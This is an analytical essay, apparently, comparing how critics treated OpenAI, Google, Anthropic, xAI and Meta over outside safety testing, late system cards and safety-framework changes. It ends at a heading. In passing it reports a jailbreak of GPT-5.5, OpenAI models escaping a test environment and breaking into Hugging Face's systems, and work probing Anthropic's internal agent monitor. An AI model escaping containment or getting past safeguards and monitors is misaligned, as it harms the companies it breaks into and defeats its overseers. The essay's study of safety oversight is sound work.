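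Testers can also find a serious flaw in a short test without being able to confirm that it was fixed. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting past its safeguards on dangerous cyber requests, in just six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it.

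The same problem arises whenever testers get an early version. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for its seven days of testing, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. That statement partly answers the former employee's objection, but it doesn't show how long the assessors had with the final version.

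An access window also doesn't show how long testers spent working. Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. The model launched on 5 February, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

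The table leaves out the testing that companies do on their own models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. The Financial Times' sources included OpenAI staff, so part of their complaint was about internal testing, and no other company has published a comparable figure for that.

The table also favours companies that disclose nothing. Many models had outside testing of unknown length, and a company that discloses three days of testing looks worse than one that allowed two and did not disclose it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

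### How critics reacted to the other companies

Versions of the Financial Times report appeared within days in City AM, on ZDNET, in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Reactions to Anthropic's short testing windows were quieter and more technical. Eight insiders complaining to a newspaper make a better story than a figure in a company's own system card, so the gap in coverage is a sign that OpenAI got more attention, not that critics held it to a stricter standard.

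Some critics applied the same standard to all developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented on the April 2025 report that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that "they're all in a rush". When Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues complained that evaluators still got "days rather than weeks", their example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They cited METR and OpenAI for recent improvements, including longer evaluations, so their paper is, if anything, more critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

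In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim harshly criticized OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 but added that this was "not just an OpenAI problem". He wrote that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same, and that a recent leak suggested Anthropic's security was not good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. Hashim had a reason to direct his main criticism at OpenAI, because Anthropic was then keeping its comparable model, Mythos, from the general public.

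Anthropic had also faced pressure on the forums over outside testing. One critic urged it to promise METR better access than before, ahead of each release, and the freedom to publish. An Anthropic employee had argued that nobody could yet carry out a full third-party audit. The critic replied that METR wanted to try but had lacked the access to do it properly.

Campaigners accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because it would not say whether governments had tested the model. A forum commenter thought the letter understated the case, arguing that denying the UK institute access before release removes much of the institute's reason to exist. Another commenter accepted that Google had not fully complied but didn't care much about those particular promises.

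Anthropic seems to have drawn milder criticism than Google for shutting the same institute out of pre-release testing. UK officials worried that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, a complaint more about foreigners losing access than about recklessness. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* asked why the institute could test Mythos 5 but not its successor. The cases differ, since METR and some American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, while Google named no outside tester. The milder reaction may reflect favouritism towards Anthropic, but it doesn't support the claim that critics singled out OpenAI.

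### Judging OpenAI by GPT-4

OpenAI's critics can reply that they were comparing the company with its own past practice, so the week METR had to test Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is irrelevant. On this view, OpenAI had once given testers six months, knew what they had found in that time, and then cut the time to days while its models became more dangerous.

This complaint is reasonable, and OpenAI probably did remove some outside scrutiny, but the fall from six months to one week exaggerates how much. With GPT-4, experts spent the six months exploring an unfamiliar kind of system by hand, while METR's later windows were for running a more established set of tests. OpenAI also involved more kinds of tester over time. Its account of external testing, published after GPT-5, lists outside assessments of scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things.

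The Financial Times report also came out when METR's testing periods were getting longer, which is awkward for the critics. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven months before the report. By the time it appeared, OpenAI was giving METR two or three weeks with o3, and it gave at least as long with GPT-5 in summer 2025. The testers who spoke to the newspaper may well have had only days, since different groups get different amounts of time.

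A critic who judges companies by their own past should also have been stern with Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company. Within a year, one evaluator, the UK institute, got less access to Anthropic's models before release. It had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 less than three months later. It later tested Mythos 5 but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

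### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 the debate shifted away from testing in the last few weeks before a release. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development. By that reasoning, giving outsiders twenty business days to test before release would not have helped.

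The alternative is to put outsiders inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but could not query the model involved. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

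Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

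OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

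Critics soon pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

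In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a prolific writer on AI, was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". This is harsher than saying OpenAI did less than Meta or xAI, neither of which comes up in the complaint. But the criticism reflects a real difference in the terms, since Anthropic's had come closer to employee-like access a month earlier.

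Anthropic's arrangement has its own weakness, which emerged within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Apollo's work at OpenAI runs into 2027, so it is too early to compare how much each company removes from its evaluators' reports.

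## Missing and late safety reports

Between February 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released at least one powerful model without a system card. Some cards came out weeks later and others never did. Critics commented on nearly every case, so the cases are a good test of whether they treated OpenAI more harshly than its rivals for the same omission.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Delay | Company's explanation |
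|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Limited release |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | "Experimental" release |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Never published | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | An adviser said xAI had run tests |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgrade) | February 2026 | Later | Unclear | Its framework did not require one |
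| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | Never published | Apparently, same underlying model as GPT-5.4 Thinking |

### Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web, often for tens of minutes, and then writes a long report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro tier got it first, on 2 February. The agent ran on o3, which OpenAI had not yet released in any other form. It scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The leading model had scored 8.3 percent shortly before, though Deep Research had the advantage of web access.

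OpenAI told Zvi Mowshowitz that it had tested Deep Research, rated it "medium" risk, and would publish a system card once it opened the tool to the cheaper Plus tier. It did so, and OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, the day Willison (2025) noted that Plus subscribers were getting access.

The critics did not accept that a $200 product was a limited release. In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone could pay, and judged that the release went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. He had a little sympathy for OpenAI's hurry, because the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had just surprised the industry. Miles Brundage was sad to see no system card and no discussion of red-teaming, and added that releasing products in stages doesn't entitle a company to release anything it likes at a high price.

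Seven weeks later Google also released a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card, but anyone could use this one for free. Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google then told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

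Google followed with a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the launch (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A longer technical report came out in late June.

Google kept adding to the card in the meantime. By 9 May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could do severe harm, and it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach that higher level in any category. Google also said that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach that level. It runs these tests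 at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, so the card doesn't rule out Bankston's suspicion that some of the testing came after the launch.

Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It has a reasonable argument, since the White House text required a report but set no deadline. But a company that chooses its own date can wait until the report hardly matters. OpenAI released o3 as a standalone model, with a system card, on the day Google's card appeared. In Google's card, o3 beat the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the seven benchmarks with scores for both. The public had no safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro for most or all of the time that it was arguably the best model in the world.

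The two companies' delays differed by one day. Google's was still somewhat worse, because Google released the model to everyone without a published risk rating. OpenAI restricted access, gave its rating when asked, and said what would trigger publication.

### GPT-4.1 and the scope of the promises

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to software developers. It said it would not publish a safety report because its reasoning models, such as o3, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, which meant that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

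The scores mostly support this. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the model scored 66.3 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7 percent for the older o1 and 77.2 percent for o3-mini. The exception was coding, where GPT-4.1 completed 54.6 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 41.0 percent for o1 and 49.3 percent for o3-mini. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a leading model for coding in the same post.

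OpenAI had not applied this rule to GPT-4.5 two months earlier. GPT-4.5 also trailed o1 on science, mathematics and SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI (2025) published a system card for it. The company then told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 in July and that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many important tasks, so it was moving customers to a model without a safety report.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on whether the "current industry frontier" in the White House commitments stays fixed at July 2023 or moves over time. The commitments covered Gemini 2.5 Pro on either reading, because it was far stronger than the models of July 2023 and Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

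GPT-4.1 was within scope only if the frontier stays fixed when better models come out. A moving frontier would exclude it, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier, and that model beat GPT-4.1 on all six benchmarks for which Google's model card gives both scores. GPT-4.1 probably fell outside the Seoul commitments too, since it did not match the best models available.

Which company looks worse also depends on the reading. If the frontier is fixed, OpenAI's breach is clearer, because it never published a report it owed the public, whereas Google published one late under a promise with no deadline. If the frontier moves, OpenAI owed no report under the White House text, and only Google can be accused of a breach. People who condemn Google because its model was the best in the world, and OpenAI because it skipped a report on a weaker one, need to say which reading they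 are using.

Promises aside, Google's omission probably left the public knowing less about severe risks than OpenAI's did. Someone worried about GPT-4.1 could read OpenAI's card for o3-mini and, two days after GPT-4.1's release, the card for o3, which described models that were better at most things. If those models were not dangerous enough to hold back, GPT-4.1 probably wasn't either. Nobody could make that inference about Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, because no company had published safety tests of a generally available model that was clearly as strong.

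This reassurance about GPT-4.1 is limited, especially for coding, where the model outperformed o3-mini. Kahn and Nolan note that outsiders still can't tell whether it crossed any of OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI also never published the missing safety report, while Google published its own after 22 days.

Critics objected when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* mentioned the complaints when OpenAI later added the model to ChatGPT. But much of the coverage mentioned the missing card alongside similar omissions by Google and Meta, in articles mainly about Google.

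### Grok 4, Llama 4 and Anthropic's reports

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, at about the time its chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting racist and antisemitic messages. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he had not wanted to comment because he worked for a competitor. He then called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and methods of suicide. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless".

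Both worked for companies that compete with xAI, which is a reason for some caution. But according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Marks acknowledged that OpenAI and Google had problems too. He distinguished them from xAI because he thought they did something to assess safety before release and document what they found, and xAI did not.

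Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had run some tests for dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside xAI could check this at the time. The model card xAI published is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch, so Grok 4 went without a report for almost twice as long as Deep Research or Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI's only promise about such reports was the clause it had accepted at Seoul.

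Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025 with a model card, avoiding the long delays at Google and xAI, but safety researchers criticised the card for lack of detail. It was about as short as Google's six-page report. Such a thin card was a poor basis for letting people download Llama 4's weights, because Meta couldn't reverse that decision.

Critics who complained about the other companies tended to cite Anthropic as one that did publish safety reports. Transformer contrasted it with Google in March 2025, and Barak contrasted it with xAI that July. This suggests that Anthropic had no comparable lapse with a flagship model, but none of these critics claimed to have checked every release, and they could have missed a late report on a minor model.

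### Stronger versions of the same model

A company can improve a finished model's results by using more computing power on each answer, for instance by having the model attempt a problem many times and picking the best attempt. OpenAI and Google both sell expensive versions of their models that work roughly like this, and have released them without a separate safety report.

In February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing safety results. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it seemed "nuts" if Google had not produced a model card. Google first gave a statement that it had to correct. It eventually said that the upgrade did not trigger its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run extra tests and would share the results soon.

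Google later reported that Deep Think did not look more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for its extra running cost. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz called both the delay and the claim that no testing was required unacceptable. He wanted people to praise Anthropic and OpenAI for doing better, even if they had fallen short in some ways.

About three weeks later, on 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card it published that day, *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), covered only the standard version. Yet the Pro version led several independent tests and came just behind Google's models on others, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*.

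In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe discovering the pattern by accident. They had mistakenly spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the results were surprisingly good. When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare with theirs, they found none for the Pro version. They estimated that for about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model at biology tasks that could help with both medicine and weapons.

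Mahajan and a co-author first wrote that nobody seemed to have noticed the missing safety reports, then corrected themselves. Brundage and Mowshowitz had both complained in 2025 that o3-pro had no system card. OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same, but Brundage objected that a *system* card is supposed to cover more than the model. OpenAI partly accepted this with GPT-5, when it ran biology tests on the Pro version because extra computing power could raise the scores and the model was already close to a risk threshold. Mahajan and the co-author could not tell whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, though they thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

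Google's omission was again worse. Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet released, so even the underlying model had no card. OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking on the day it released the Pro version.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, offered the best defence of Google. He argued that critics were focused on the wrong problem, because anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already get similar results from existing models. He wanted companies to test each model with a large computing budget from the start, so that a version like Deep Think would add little new risk. The proposal is sensible, but it also excuses OpenAI's own practice with its Pro models.

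### The SB 53 allegation

The most serious accusation against OpenAI in early 2026 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose safety report came out on time. OpenAI published the system card on 5 February 2026, the day it released the model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the framework seemed to require extra safeguards at this level against the model misbehaving while OpenAI's staff used it, such as by deceiving them or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. If that is right, OpenAI may have violated SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

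OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes.

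Calvin wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can write and change their own plans as long as they follow them and are honest about them.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The model solved none of the realistic hacking scenarios from Irregular, a security firm, which required planning over many stages. But a US government testing body saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work. OpenAI wrote that its hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also conceded that its internal monitoring could not prevent harm because it checked the model's actions only afterwards.

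The allegation is plausible, mainly because OpenAI announced its interpretation in the same document that reported the model's high rating. Since OpenAI has to follow its own rules, it should have explained what they meant before they first applied. However, OpenAI itself disclosed the problem, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

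Johnston repeated the accusation in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, he argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The question is fair for those models, but they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the break-in is weak evidence about whether OpenAI complied in February.

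### Who got the harsher treatment

Google drew the strongest public reaction to a late report. Three days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and said that the company had broken its promises to the US government. Transformer also criticised OpenAI over Deep Research in the same article, but more briefly, and mentioned that OpenAI had provided some information about its testing when asked. PauseAI then planned a protest against Google DeepMind for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, which would make it the group's largest protest to date.

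At the end of August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". By then the model card had been out for more than four months. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they asked Google to:

- count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would stop companies from avoiding a report by calling a release "experimental";
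- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable;
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Google did not say in that statement whether the institute had tested the model before its release.

OpenAI faced nothing like this for Deep Research or GPT-4.1, or for the missing reports on its Pro models. Specialists made a few complaints about the missing Pro reports, which then got so little attention that two researchers thought they were the first to notice. The evidence on missing and late reports therefore goes against the claim that critics were harsher on OpenAI.

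This doesn't show that the critics were biased in OpenAI's favour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was free and arguably the best model available, and Google had said less about the model's risks. British lawmakers also had reason to care because Google DeepMind is based in London and their government had co-hosted the summit where Google made its promise. PauseAI was also fairly careful in its accusation, saying that the late report violated only the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but that Google explicitly violated them by refusing to say whether governments had tested the model.

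The SB 53 allegation is harsher in one respect, because it accuses OpenAI of breaking the law. Critics couldn't have accused Google or xAI of breaking SB 53 with their 2025 releases, because it was not yet in force. Google's Deep Think upgrade came after the law took effect, however, and OpenAI's defenders could fairly ask why Calvin's complaint about it didn't mention the law. One possible reason is that no rule Google had published clearly required a separate report for a more expensive way of running a model, whereas the Midas Project could point to a particular safeguard in OpenAI's framework. Calvin criticised both OpenAI and Google in the same month, and was, if anything, blunter about Google.

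## Changes to the companies' safety frameworks

Even under SB 53, a company can usually remove a rule from its safety framework if it finds the rule too burdensome. The fairest way to compare the companies is by their marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all added or broadened such a clause within six months of each other.

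### Four versions of the same clause

When METR first proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested that a company could keep going if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else to stop them. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the proposal and now works at Anthropic, quotes this suggestion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

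The companies' versions, which GovAI collected in October 2025, differ a good deal in how easily a company could use them.

| Version | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | To consult governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has crossed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | To admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
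| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a model with "high" or "critical" capability and no comparable safeguards | To announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |

Anthropic's 2024 version was much broader than its first. The rival's conduct still had to pose a serious risk to the world, but catastrophe no longer had to be imminent, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments before acting. Anthropic left this change out of its list of the most notable ones, which it reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In that list, Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

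Google DeepMind's clause was vaguer. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower version for security. Under that version, it may protect a model less if other public models are about as capable and have weaker protection.

Meta defines a model's danger partly by comparison with other models. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies might both fall below the threshold, because an attacker without access to one could use the other.

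OpenAI accepted the most conditions on relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has actually crossed the relevant threshold, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross it. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic assumed in its clause that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

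OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival would still allow it to weaken its safeguards substantially. If OpenAI's safeguards rated eight out of ten and the rival's rated two, OpenAI could drop to three and keep its promise. The promise would, however, stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other.

### How these clauses can raise total risk

GovAI finds it intuitive that a second dangerous model may add little to the first, but thinks companies will often get the comparison wrong.

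A company using the clause has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Companies struggle to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underrate those safeguards.

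Even if a company is right that a rival's model is poorly guarded, releasing a second such model can add to the danger. If a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, the second model makes no difference only if the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because different models have different strengths.

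Other harms grow with every careless release. More people will get bad medical advice if more people use models that give it. Each additional model also adds to the risk of losing control. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent.

Small, defensible exceptions by several companies could also add up to a large risk that nobody had agreed to. GovAI adds that a regulator would be unlikely to let an aviation company cut safety measures just because a competitor had caused more deaths.

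This applies to all four developers, but if anything less to OpenAI, which at least has to consider the effect on total risk before it relaxes any safety requirement.

### How critics received the clauses

Anthropic's broader clause seems to have drawn little attention in October 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, introduced the new policy as "here at last" and repeated the company's summary. Sixteen months later, many critics still thought Anthropic had made an almost unconditional promise.

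Meta got a mixed but polite reception. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy commended the company for keeping its Seoul promise to publish a framework, and found it refreshing that Meta admitted some models might be too dangerous to release. But it also complained of "concerning omissions and ambiguities".

OpenAI's clause drew sharper criticism. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the company, said that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions and that the clause was a sign of a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said this race was "speeding up", though he blamed "these companies" in general. A later forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, called the clause convoluted and noted that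 OpenAI itself would assess whether the change increased risk.

The evidence here supports the charge of a double standard. OpenAI was the last of the four to adopt such a clause, and its version had the most conditions, yet it drew the most pointed criticism on record. In the critics' defence, OpenAI's clause was easier to find. It has its own section, "Marginal risk", in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, while Anthropic's was in a footnote. That is a reasonable excuse for reporters on a deadline, but not for specialists, who had had six months to read the footnote.

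Some specialists looked at more than one company. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz acknowledged that other laboratories also did several of the things he criticised at OpenAI, and said he tried to point this out. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI compared five companies' frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It concluded that the laboratories had no adequate strategy against catastrophe and communicated in ways that hid the hard problems. The comparison shows MIRI applying one standard to several companies, but it used OpenAI's 2023 framework and so does not show what MIRI thought of the new clause.

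The reception of earlier frameworks is also evidence against a general bias against OpenAI. When OpenAI published its first one in December 2023, the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* called it "a good day for AI safety", although its author worried a day later that the risk thresholds were far too high. Google DeepMind published its first framework five months after OpenAI's, and the post *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* complained that it used the word "aim" a lot and never used the word "commit".

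### OpenAI stops testing for persuasion

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the risks it tests for before releasing a model. The worry was that a model might manipulate people well enough to swing an election or run a highly effective propaganda campaign. OpenAI said it would instead handle this risk by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watching for misuse after release.

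Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the framework an example of the industry's hubris. She said persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people under authoritarian governments.

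A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the change. The researcher said that persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with it.

This defence is fairly good, since the harm from propaganda depends on who spreads it and how widely, and a company can see that better once people are using the model. But monitoring after release can't stop a campaign that succeeds before anyone notices it. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, so it evidently thought tests were still useful.

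Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no persuasion threshold either. The revision also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with a mention of cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, notes that the company gave no explanation and suggests that it might now think these risks unlikely to become catastrophic. OpenAI had explained its decision, but Etzioni and Radsch read it less charitably. Because these are different critics, the contrast doesn't show that any of them applied different standards to the two companies.

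Reactions to the rest of OpenAI's revision were mixed. The company said it would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, whereas its previous limit was "medium". The old limit applied to the risk left over after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, but he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

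In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how it designs its protections and checks that they work. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter AI Lab Watch called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it covered misaligned models used inside the company, but still "totally inadequate".

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

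Anthropic made the most controversial revision by any of the five developers on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy removed a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the required safeguards were not ready in time. The commitment dated from the original 2023 policy, which set out a series of AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models.

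The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But it moved some of its more demanding future safeguards to the industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a full case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

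Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them, as an exception, if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

#### Anthropic's reasons

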